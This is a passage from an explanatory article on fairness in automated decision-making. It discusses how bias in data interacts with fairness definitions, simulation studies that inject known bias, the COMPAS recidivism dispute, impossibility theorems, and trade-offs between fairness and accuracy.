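Wachter and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from 2020, when England cancelled school exams during the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted pupils' grades to match their school's past results. A strong pupil at a school with weak results could receive a lower grade than she deserved, and this disproportionately affected ethnic minority pupils. After a public outcry, officials raised grades in line with teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues say this corrected only the technical bias, because it did not address the unequal education that had contributed to the weak results.

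They base their case for bias-transforming definitions on EU non-discrimination law, which they read as aiming at substantive equality (changing conditions so that people have a real chance) and not merely formal equality (applying the same rule to everyone). A bias-preserving definition can allow outcomes that look like indirect discrimination under the law, which the organization would then have to justify. They therefore recommend bias-transforming definitions when decisions affect individuals.

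*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) is more cautious about deriving a definition from the law, because EU law doesn't explicitly provide one. Every fairness definition requires something to be equal, but the law leaves largely open what that should be. On this view, an organization can't show that it has treated people lawfully just by picking a definition from the transforming list.

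The terms "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" can also mislead when records are distorted. Equal opportunity counts as bias-preserving because it compares error rates, yet in Blum and Stangl's model it undoes severe bias in the data's labels. When qualified people are missing from the data, enforcing demographic parity, which counts as bias-transforming, causes a fair classifier to make wrong decisions. The distinction seems most useful once an organization has good reason to think its records are accurate.

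A moral argument for demographic parity is that organizations should correct differences that injustice produced. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) describes this argument and gives the example of schools that encourage boys to study science more than they encourage equally talented girls. It also warns that enforcing equal selection rates might harm the group they are meant to help.

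*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) distinguishes "life's bias", the unequal influences that act between birth and the employer's assessment, from measurement bias in the assessment itself. In the paper's reconstruction, Friedler and colleagues' framework supports demographic parity only if there is measurement bias. If records are accurate, the framework implies that demographic parity should not be used, even if life's bias was severe.

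Hertweck and colleagues also reject the natural way to give the framework more moral content, which is to require demographic parity if and only if the differences between groups come from measurement error or unjust social conditions. They give two counterexamples and conclude that the justice of the differences can't alone determine whether to require parity.

Part of the remaining problem is who bears the loss if a decision goes badly. Silva discusses a business owner who wants a loan but faces prejudice from local customers. The prejudice is unfair, but it makes the business more likely to fail, and a loan could leave the owner in debt. A bank that refuses the loan for this reason treats the prejudice as unchangeable. Silva proposes spreading the risk, for example through public or charitable funds that cover some of the losses, or through schemes that let university students transfer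 to a programme that suits them better.

The employer faces a similar choice. To achieve demographic parity, it would have to select 120 extra people from B, most of whom would be unqualified if it picked them at random. If it dismissed them after a few months, they would bear much of the burden of B's poor schooling. If it paid to train them, the employer would bear more of that burden itself. The recorded selection rates would be the same in both cases.

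## Testing the match on data with known bias

The results that match definitions to biases hold only for the forms of bias they assume. Researchers can test these results by creating the bias themselves. They start with data they treat as fair, distort it in one known way by a set amount, and train models on the result, with and without a fairness constraint. They then score the models against the original data. Anthis and Veitch's experiment on census records followed this pattern.

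The certificate example shows why the choice of scoring data matters. The table uses two of the earlier distortions: label bias, where assessors fail 200 of B's 500 qualified applicants, and selection on the outcome, where 400 of B's 700 qualified people never apply. In each test, a program searches for the rule with the fewest recorded errors, with and without a requirement of equal selection rates.

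| Injected bias in B | Constraint | Accuracy on the distorted data | Accuracy on the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | None | 75% | 65% |
| Label bias | Demographic parity | 74% | 80% |
| Selection on the outcome | None | 80% | 80% |
| Selection on the outcome | Demographic parity | 76% | 77% |

Under label bias, the unconstrained program rejects everyone in B, and the constraint prevents this. Under selection bias, the unconstrained program already finds the right rule. The constraint makes it reject 120 certificate holders from A to match B's lower rate. Among all potential applicants, the new rule selects 38% of A and 50% of B. The unconstrained rule looks better on the distorted data in both tests, but it is actually better only under selection bias.

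The simulation by Wick and colleagues (2019) was an influential early experiment of this kind. In some of their tests, models trained with a fairness constraint were more accurate on the clean data than models trained without one. Favier and colleagues conclude that the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy is false, because researchers usually measure both on biased data. This seems too strong as a general claim, since in the last row of the table the constraint reduces accuracy on the clean data as well.

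A single experiment can refute the claim that a constraint always works. Successes are harder to generalize because they apply to the form of bias the researcher injected, and real bias may take another form. The experiments also can't show which bias a real dataset contains. And someone has to decide what counts as clean data, which is partly a moral question when the bias is historical.

### A generator for several kinds of bias

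Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes Bias on Demand, a program that generates artificial people with chosen biases. Baumann developed it with four researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. With the settings they used, its main equations are roughly:

- resources = random amount − a × G
- merit = resources − 2 × Q − b × G + noise
- recorded resources = resources − c × G + noise
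- recorded merit = merit − d × G + noise

G is 1 for people in the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. Resources might stand for salary, and Q is another feature, such as the part of a city where someone lives. A person's true outcome is positive if their merit is above a cut-off, and their recorded label is positive if their recorded merit is above the same cut-off.

The parameters a to d set the strength of each bias. Historical bias is controlled by a and b, which make people in the disadvantaged group actually worse off. Measurement bias is controlled by c and d, which change only the records, and d produces label bias. With all four at zero, the trained model was right 86% of the time, selected 43% of each group and met all the group fairness definitions tested.

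Baumann and co-authors raised one bias at a time from 0 to 9. For each setting, they simulated 100,000 people, trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. They compared the ordinary model with one that did not use group membership as an input, and with versions that used different thresholds for each group to meet a fairness definition.

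| Injected bias | Leaving out group | Enforcing demographic parity | Enforcing equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, on resources | No effect on the gaps | Equal selection rates, but lower accuracy and wider gaps in true positive rates | Equal true positive rates with no loss of accuracy, but wider gaps in predictive values |
| Measurement, on resources | Creates gaps under every definition and lowers accuracy | No gaps | No gaps |
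| Historical, on the outcome | Equal selection rates | Much as for historical bias on resources | Much as for historical bias on resources |
| Measurement, on the label | Removes the bias | Removes the bias | Fails to equalize the real true positive rates |

The row for measurement bias on resources shows a risk of fairness through unawareness. The ordinary model had no gaps because it could use group membership to correct the distorted feature, much as an employer who knows which applicants had coaching can subtract five points from their test scores. Without group membership, the model could not make that correction.

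Under label bias, only the two methods that ignore the recorded label worked. The others equalized error rates or predictive values against the wrong labels. A developer with only those labels would have concluded that the model was fair and accurate when it was neither.

Leaving people out of the data mattered only if they differed from those who were kept. Randomly removing members of the disadvantaged group had no effect unless almost none of them remained. Keeping mainly the members with few resources created large gaps in selection rates and true positive rates.

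### Why demographic parity did so well

Baumann and co-authors point out that demographic parity fully corrected label bias only because the bias was linear. Everyone in the disadvantaged group lost the same amount of recorded merit, apart from random noise, so a lower threshold for that group could correct the bias.

They also describe a nonlinear form of label bias, in which bank clerks are strict about repayment deadlines for women with low salaries and lenient for women with high ones. About half the women lose and half gain, so women's overall share of good labels may hardly change. A constraint on selection rates would then have little to correct, although many labels are wrong.

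This limits what demographic parity can do even when the data are complete and base rates are equal. The fair classifier still passes the check, but training may find a different classifier that also passes. In the certificate example, suppose the assessors fail 350 of the 400 qualified certificate holders in B and pass 100 of the 400 unqualified people without certificates. The records for B then show 40% of people without certificates as qualified, but only 10% of certificate holders. A program that enforces demographic parity will select 500 certificate holders from A and 500 people without certificates from B, 400 of whom are unqualified.

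Leaving out group worked in the simulation partly because none of the other inputs were connected with group. Real data often contain proxies for group, which can carry the bias in the labels into the model.

### Choosing the clean data

Researchers can inject historical bias in the same way but score models against different data. Baumann et al. scored models against outcomes in the unequal world, where some people really had fewer resources. By that standard, demographic parity makes a model less accurate. *ProbLog4Fairness* uses data based on the same generator but scores models against a world without the historical disadvantage. An applicant who would default because of past discrimination counts as a bad risk in the unequal world but may count as a good one in the world without that disadvantage.

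*ProbLog4Fairness* also tests the case where the groups' true base rates differ and label bias widens the difference. The methods that enforce demographic parity removed the whole gap, including the real part. Modeling the label bias directly removed only the part caused by the bias, but this required knowing how common label errors were. When the true error probability was 0.3, the model did best if the developer assumed 0.3, and being slightly off did little harm.

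### How rankings change with the bias

Most of these tests train a model once, but a lender keeps making decisions and learns only from the loans it grants. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) used Bias on Demand to simulate such a lender in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*. They compared five lending strategies, none with an explicit fairness constraint. The basic strategy updated its model with the results of past loans. Three others also lent to some doubtful applicants to learn about them. The fifth estimated what the lender would have gained or lost on the loans it refused.

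Lee and colleagues scored the strategies against the applicants' true ability to repay. No strategy was fairest under every bias, and on one measure of fairness the rankings reversed between bias types. The fifth strategy did well under historical and measurement bias on the outcome. It did worst when the bank saw a distorted measure of applicants' resources, because its estimates for refused loans relied on the same distorted measure.

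The individual rankings are hard to rely on. The main text reports that the fifth strategy cost little or no profit, but it was consistently the least profitable in the wider set of tests in the appendix. The paper also describes group 1 as the advantaged majority in one place, while its equations lower that group's scores. The broader finding, that the best strategy depends on the bias, fits what Baumann and co-authors found for fairness definitions.

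Rankings also depend on how researchers measure fairness. In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications under 16 combinations of prejudice and unequal group sizes. When they trained on all the data at once, a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16. But that constraint directly targets the gap in selection rates, which was part of their fairness score along with the gap in true positive rates. An equalized odds constraint ranked first for predictive performance in 14 of the 16.

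### From artificial data to patients

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) provides a toolkit that matches 12 techniques to the biases they are meant to correct, so a developer can look up a bias and find a method to apply. For example, label bias is matched with changing labels near the decision boundary, and underrepresentation of a group with generating extra artificial cases. When groups differ in what predicts the outcome, the matching technique is to train a separate model for each group.

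The researchers first tested the techniques on artificial clinical datasets, each with a flaw that one of the techniques should correct. On average, a single technique reduced the equalized odds gap by 1.8 percentage points, and a combination reduced it by 3.3. These gains are modest for datasets designed to suit the techniques. The researchers don't describe scoring the results separately against undistorted labels, an omission that matters most for the techniques aimed at label bias.

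They then predicted strokes within two years among 11,160 US patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and compared groups defined by race and sex.

| Approach | Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One technique | 22.3% | Grew by 7.2 points |
| Several techniques combined | 26.2% | Grew by 16.3 points |

Some combinations worked well. For a random forest, reweighing the records and training on balanced samples of each group reduced the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4, with almost no change in accuracy. But with so many runs, some will look good by chance.

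The poor results don't prove that the pairings are wrong. Nobody knew which biases the patients' records contained, so many of the techniques may have been correcting for biases that weren't there. The test patients also came from different states and a later period, and 14.8% of them had a stroke, compared with 7.1% of the patients used for development. The test set included only 679 Black patients. If they had strokes at the overall rate, there would have been about 50 cases each among Black men and Black women, a small number for estimating a true positive rate. Still, the results show that choosing a technique by its label in a toolkit doesn't replace finding the source of the bias.

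### When the test labels are also wrong

Outside a simulation, developers usually have to test a model on labels from the same source as its training labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, show how misleading this can be. Segmentation models mark which pixels belong to an object. The researchers took CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face pictures with outlines, and shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the women's pictures while leaving the men's unchanged. They measured accuracy by overlap, the area that the predicted and reference outlines share divided by the total area they cover together.

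When the share of altered pictures rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women in overlap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points against the original outlines. The altered labels therefore overstated the gap at 50% and understated it at 75%. This is probably because the model had more shrunken outlines to learn from and reproduced them more consistently for women, so its results matched the altered test labels better and the original outlines worse.

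This change in the gap occurred without any fairness method, but Parikh and colleagues also tested several. With half of the women's pictures altered, constraints based on equalized odds and demographic parity left the true gap at 5.6 to 5.8 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training. The constraints did better on a set of skin images with several annotators, reducing the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14, though average overlap also fell by about two points.

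Their own method nearly closed the gap in the face pictures, reducing it to 0.5 points. It learns how annotators outlined each group, then draws every outline in the style used for the group with cleaner labels. The developer must therefore know which group has cleaner labels, or guess it from the training process.

They also tried to detect the wrong labels without the original ones, by looking for pixels where a model's confident predictions differed from the labels. The share of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% with no alterations to 15.0% with half of the pictures altered, while for men it stayed at about 3%. When they altered all of the women's pictures, the signs of error became weaker because the model had learned the errors, so this kind of check is least reliable when the bias is most severe.

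### Datasets with two sets of labels

A better test uses data with both biased and less biased labels for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2023) created such a dataset from records of 856 secondary-school students. They gave annotators facts about each student, such as study time and alcohol use, and asked them to predict whether the student would pass an exam. They also primed the annotators, which biased the predictions against boys. The actual exam results are the less biased labels, although they may reflect unequal schooling.

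The advantage over a simulation is that real people made the errors, so the errors need not follow a simple equation. When *ProbLog4Fairness* compared methods on this dataset, standard fairness methods looked better on the annotators' predictions than on the exam results. *ABCFair* (2024) reports a similar result for SchoolPerformance, a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased labels. A team that chose a method by its score on ordinary test data could therefore have picked one of the worst.

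Such datasets are rare and often small. *ProbLog4Fairness* estimated the annotators' error rates from the paired labels, but only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed the exam. A simpler model that set the rate of wrongly predicted passes to zero did better than the one that included every type of error, possibly because there were too few failing students to estimate that rate well.

### A test for a team's own data

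A team can use the same approach to find out how far its choice of definition depends on what it assumes about its data.

1. Write down the conclusions that matter, such as "the classifier treats qualified people alike in both groups".
2. List the suspected biases and a plausible range of strengths for each, using re-examined cases or outside statistics where possible.
3. Create clean data for each suspected bias. If the team has labels it trusts, it can inject the bias into them. Otherwise it should work backwards to a version of the truth that would have produced its records, because adding bias to records that are already biased gives a mixture of the two.
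4. Train each candidate model on the biased data and score it against the clean version, separately for each group.
5. Repeat the test with errors that depend on people's features, and with several biases at once.
6. Keep the conclusions that hold in every plausible version, and collect more data to settle the others.

The employer has no labels it trusts, so it would start from the four explanations in the earlier section on sources of bias, each of which gives a different version of the truth. In both label-bias versions, the assessors failed qualified people in B and passed 50 unqualified people in A, 10 with certificates and 40 without. A therefore has 450 qualified people rather than 500, and 390 of them have certificates. The table shows how the classifier, which selects everyone with a certificate, performs against each version. For selection bias, the table covers everyone who might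 have applied.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Selection rates, A and B | True positive rates, A and B | False positive rates, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias, equal base rates | 86% | 50% and 38% | 87% (390 of 450) and 80% (360 of 450) | 20% and 4% |
| Label bias, equal chances given the certificate | 84% | 50% and 38% | 87% (390 of 450) and 80% (296 of 371) | 20% and 13% |
| Selection bias | 80% | 50% and 50% | 80% (400 of 500) and 80% (560 of 700) | 20% and 20% |
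| No distortion | 80% | 50% and 38% | 80% (400 of 500) and 80% (240 of 300) | 20% and 20% |

The classifier actually meets equalized odds in only two of the four versions. If there is label bias, qualified people in B have a lower chance of selection than qualified people in A, but the records don't show this. The 12-point gap in selection rates is real in three versions but disappears in the fourth, where qualified people in B stayed away.

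Enforcing demographic parity by rejecting 120 certificate holders from A would lower accuracy by three to four points in every version. This loss counts against using parity to correct the records, but not against using it to make up for B's worse schools, because accuracy doesn't measure whether the employer should do that.

In all four versions, most people in both groups who have a certificate are qualified, and most who don't have one are not. The employer can also calculate how much bias would overturn this conclusion. B has 620 applicants without a certificate, and the records list 60 of them as qualified. For most of the 620 to be qualified, the assessors would have to be wrong about more than 250 of the other 560, or about 45%. Re-examining a sample of those 560, as suggested earlier, would show whether errors are nearly that common.

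## Settling conflicts between definitions, and with accuracy

Fairness definitions can conflict even when the data are perfect. If the employer's records are right, its classifier meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity, and it could meet all three only by selecting nobody. The dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, was a conflict of this kind.

### The COMPAS dispute

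COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested, rated higher-risk | 1,369 | 505 |
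| Re-arrested, rated low-risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not re-arrested, rated higher-risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not re-arrested, rated low-risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of the higher-risk who were re-arrested | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the gap in false positive rates. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias and relied on predictive parity, the last row of the table.

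Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in error rates even at a higher cut-off than the one ProPublica used, which some critics thought was too low. Defendants' records did not explain the whole gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

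Both sides calculated correctly, but the dataset they shared had a flaw. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that ProPublica lacked two years of follow-up for people screened after 1 April 2014, but dropped only those with no new arrest. Keeping the rest added 998 people who had reoffended and raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. As described in the section on matching, this selection on the outcome barely changed the error rates but made the predictive values wrong. The mistake therefore affected Northpointe's argument more than ProPublica's. If it affected both groups equally, the correct predictive values would be about 54% and 50%, which are lower but no further apart.

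### Why the figures had to disagree

Chouldechova showed that four quantities are tied together in any group. In the notation of this article, with p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

To see why, take a group of n people.

1. The group has p × n people with the positive outcome, and TPR × p × n of them get the positive decision.
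2. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. If PPV is 80%, for example, there is one for every four.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by (1 − p) × n, the number of people with the negative outcome, gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must therefore differ by the same factor as p/(1 − p), the odds of the positive outcome. In ProPublica's data, those odds were 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for both groups as it had for white defendants, it would still have given a higher-risk rating to 38% of black defendants with no new arrest, compared with 23% of white ones. The actual figure for black defendants was 45%, higher mainly because COMPAS also had a higher TPR for them.

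The employer has base rates of 50% and 30%. If both groups have a TPR of 80% and a PPV of 80%, the formula gives:

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 8.6%

The employer would select 240 qualified and 60 unqualified applicants from B, instead of the current 240 and 140. It can equalize any two of the three quantities, but the third will then differ.

| Quantities the employer equalizes | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | PPV, A and B |
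|---|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 63% |
| TPR and PPV | 80% and 80% | 20% and 8.6% | 80% and 80% |
| FPR and PPV | 34% and 80% | 8.6% and 8.6% | 80% and 80% |

The last two rows also require a better test for B than the trade certificate. In the last row, the employer turns away two thirds of the qualified people in A. Chouldechova found a similar problem with COMPAS. Giving black defendants the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who were arrested again, rather than 28%. Chouldechova therefore thinks it may be best, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ between groups.

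Part of the argument concerns the consequences of a rating. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, then among people who don't reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a penalty of one year, black defendants who didn't reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who didn't, and predictive parity would not reduce this difference.

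Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. When error rates are equal across groups, a gap in base rates produces a gap in selection rates, as in the running example. The selection gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, in which case it is useless.

### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

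- Calibration within groups: the stricter version of calibration, in which scores are correct as probabilities in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. It applies to any method of scoring, so a judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limit.

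A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people with the positive outcome and y the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. If x is below 1, the equation rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x), which has only one solution for p, so both groups have the same base rate. If x is 1, then y must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

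The theorem doesn't rule out using calibrated scores to make decisions with equal error rates. Suppose the employer gives certificate holders a score of 0.80 in A and 0.63 in B, and gives people without certificates 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B. These scores are calibrated but fail both balance conditions, since qualified people average 0.68 in A and 0.52 in B, and unqualified people average 0.32 and 0.20. A single threshold of 0.5 still selects exactly the certificate holders, so the decisions meet equalized odds. Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when this combination is possible, according to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). If COMPAS's scores had met their conditions, courts could have had calibrated scores and equal error rates, though still not equal predictive values for the two ratings. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026),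 results for yes-or-no outcomes don't automatically extend to predictions of quantities such as income.

### How much room small tolerances leave

Few people would object if two groups had false positive rates of 20% and 21%. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting their three conditions requires approximately equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but their theorem doesn't quantify "approximately". *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that, for a calibrated score, a weighted average of the gaps in the two balance conditions must be at least the gap in base rates times the score's average distance from the outcome (1 or 0). For the employer, this minimum is 0.20 × 0.32, or about 6 points, and the actual gaps are 16 and 12 points.

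Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They asked which combinations of rates become possible if each measure may differ between groups by up to some tolerance. For false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, they found a formula for the share of all combinations that qualify, where t is the tolerance and g the gap in base rates:

share = 4t/g − 4t²/g²

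With the employer's 20-point gap and a 5-point tolerance, this is 75%. But accuracy is easy to equalize as a third measure, and the employer's classifier already has equal error rates and equal accuracy with no tolerance. When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with PPV, they had to count solutions on a grid by computer. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a 10-point tolerance. Solutions were most common when base rates were close to each other and to 50%.

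They describe these solutions as models, but a developer may not be able to achieve an arithmetically possible combination of rates with the features available. Their tests on real data have the same weakness. For 16 prediction tasks, they used a program to search for a group of people whose selection would meet the constraints on all three measures, with false positives making up 30% of those selected. The program had access to everyone's true outcome, which a real classifier does not.

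| Task | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a solution existed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | Any |
| School mathematics test in Ukraine | Rural 40%, urban 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Diabetes in Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian language test | Women 4%, men 11% | None |
| German test in Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |

If this program finds no solution, no classifier with that error rate can satisfy the combination of definitions. The negative results are therefore more informative than the positive ones, and a developer can use them to rule out a combination before training a model.

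Making worse decisions can also bring the gaps within a tolerance. The employer's gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV are 0, 0 and 17 points. Suppose it rejects 70 certificate holders in A and selects 70 people without certificates in their place. A's TPR falls to 72%, its FPR rises to 28% and its PPV falls to 72%, so all three gaps are now 8.4 points. The employer would now pass an audit with a 10-point tolerance that it failed before, even though it hired 42 fewer qualified people and helped nobody in B.

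### Whether every criterion is a requirement of fairness

Violating one of the conflicting criteria may not be wrong if fairness doesn't require that criterion. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness requires almost none of them. In his thought experiment, people holding coins of known bias sit in two rooms, and someone predicts which coins will land heads. Suppose room A has 500 coins with an 80% chance of heads and 500 with a 20% chance, while room B has 200 of the first kind and 800 of the second. The predictor says "heads" for every coin with an 80% chance in both rooms.

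No prediction could be more accurate or treat the rooms more evenly. On average, though, the true positive rate is 80% in room A and 50% in room B, and the false positive rate is 20% in A and 6% in B. Selection on features produced the same rates in the section on matching. With a wider mix of coins, predictive parity can fail too. Hedden concluded that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

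Robert Long made a narrower argument against requiring equal false positive rates. A group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If 500 more people from B applied, all obviously unqualified, and the employer rejected them, B's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 12%. The decisions about earlier applicants would stay the same, so it is hard to see how their treatment could become fairer or less fair.

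Deborah Hellman argued nearly the opposite. In her view, fairness concerns how a decision-maker treats people, while predictive parity concerns what it should believe about the people it selects. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, she takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the system gives one group's interests less weight. The ratio differs for the employer's classifier, even though its error rates are equal.

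Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates alone don't prove that a predictor is unfair. In the example, though, the predictor uses each coin's exact bias, and nobody has wronged the people in room B. An employer that cites the example in its defence has to show that its certificate means the same thing in both groups and that its records of who is qualified are right. Unequal error rates are still a good reason to ask for that evidence.

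### The cost in accuracy

Equal treatment of groups can also conflict with the purpose of the system. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues, considered a court that wants to prevent as much crime as possible for a given amount of detention. The best rule is to detain everyone above a single risk threshold. Several fairness definitions instead require a different threshold for each race, so the court must release some riskier defendants while detaining less risky ones. The Broward County data suggested the loss of public safety could be large. A single threshold is also fair in one sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard.

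A decision rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and the set of such rules is the Pareto frontier. Wilms and Heitz (2026) proved in *Fairness vs Performance* that when the goals are the decision-maker's benefit and a single fairness score, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to people's chances of success, with a separate threshold for each group. The frontier depends only on how those chances are distributed in each group, the benefits and losses attached to each outcome, and the fairness score, not on how a model is trained.

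The employer's frontier for demographic parity is easy to calculate if its records are right. Within each group, everyone with a certificate has the same chance, so the employer has to pick at random among them.

| Rule | Gap in selection rates | Accuracy | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select all certificate holders | 12 points | 80.0% | 640 |
| Also reject 60 certificate holders from A | 6 points | 78.2% | 592 |
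| Reject 120 instead | 0 | 76.4% | 544 |
| Select 120 people without certificates from B | 0 | 75.2% | 652 |

The first three rules are on the frontier, where closing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. The last rule is not, because it loses more accuracy for each point. This ranking assumes that hiring an unqualified person is as bad as missing a qualified one. If missing a qualified person is at least a quarter worse, selecting more people from B becomes the less harmful way to reach parity.

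A model can apply a different threshold to each group even when the protected attribute is left out. Wilms and Heitz examined a model that Liu and Vicente's method had trained on US census records to balance accuracy and equal selection rates. The model had no access to group membership, but its decisions approximated a different threshold for each group, presumably because other features revealed the group. Their theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't describe the frontier for equalized odds, which has two.

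A frontier can also be in the wrong place, because developers estimate people's chances from recorded labels, which can be wrong. In the earlier test with label bias, demographic parity appeared to lower accuracy by one point but actually raised it by 15. Under selection on the outcome, it did lower accuracy.

Errors in the data can also distort the measure of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring dataset that Sariola and colleagues resampled until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study, which typically compares employers' responses to matched applications, still showed a disparity of about 10%. Someone reading a frontier therefore needs to know where the labels came from, even if the curve looks precise.

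### Levelling down and arbitrary decisions

When the employer rejects 120 certificate holders from A, it achieves parity without hiring anyone extra from B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit made it a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake, because that view implies that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that fair machine learning often levels down, and proposed raising the results of the worse-off group instead.

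Levelling down can be on the frontier because the frontier doesn't account for whether people end up better or worse off overall. In Wilms and Heitz's artificial medical example, treatment helps patients who have a disease and harms those who don't, and the fairness score is the gap between the groups in average benefit. A decision-maker who ignored fairness would treat everyone with at least a 33% chance of having the disease. To narrow the gap, the decision-maker treats more and more of the healthy people in the better-off group, until everyone in that group is treated. To narrow it further, the decision-maker withholds treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to be ill.

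Developers can avoid such results by judging a rule by how well the worst-off group does, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, or by giving extra weight to benefits for disadvantaged groups. Under either principle, making the better-off group worse off doesn't count as an improvement. Wilms and Heitz's theorem covers both principles, so a developer can calculate the frontier for them too. The choice matters most where services can expand. An employer with a fixed number of jobs can't hire more people from B without hiring fewer from A, but a hospital may be able to improve its diagnoses for one group without harming another.

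Fairness constraints can also make individual decisions more arbitrary. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (2026), Dentcheva and Tian summarize research showing that methods designed only for accuracy and group fairness can increase the number of equally good models that give the same person different results. Retraining a model with a different random seed could then reverse someone's result.

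The employer has this problem when it rejects 120 of A's 500 certificate holders, since it has no information that distinguishes them. If it ran the random selection twice, the two runs would disagree about 36% of these people, with the same accuracy and selection rates each time. An open lottery might be a defensible way to choose between equal candidates. Telling a rejected applicant that a model found someone else more suitable is harder to defend when only the random seed determined the choice.

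### How the cause of the gap changes the conflict

All the conflicts between group definitions described above depend on unequal base rates, so it matters whether the gap is real. The table lists the four possible explanations of the employer's records. The third column shows how many times as high as the other group's A's false positive rate would have to be if the groups had equal TPR and PPV. The last two columns describe the current rule, which selects everyone with a certificate.

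| Explanation | True base rates, A and B | Forced ratio of false positive rates | PPV, A and B | FPR, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias, equal base rates | 45% and 45% | 1.0 | 78% and 95% | 20% and 4% |
| Label bias, equal chances given the certificate | 45% and 37% | 1.4 | 78% and 78% | 20% and 13% |
| Selection bias | 50% and 50% | 1.0 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% |
| No distortion | 50% and 30% | 2.3 | 80% and 63% | 20% and 20% |

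If qualified people in B did not apply, the conflict disappears when everyone who might have applied is counted, and the current rule meets every definition. If assessors failed some qualified people in B but the groups still differ in how many have certificates, only part of the conflict disappears.

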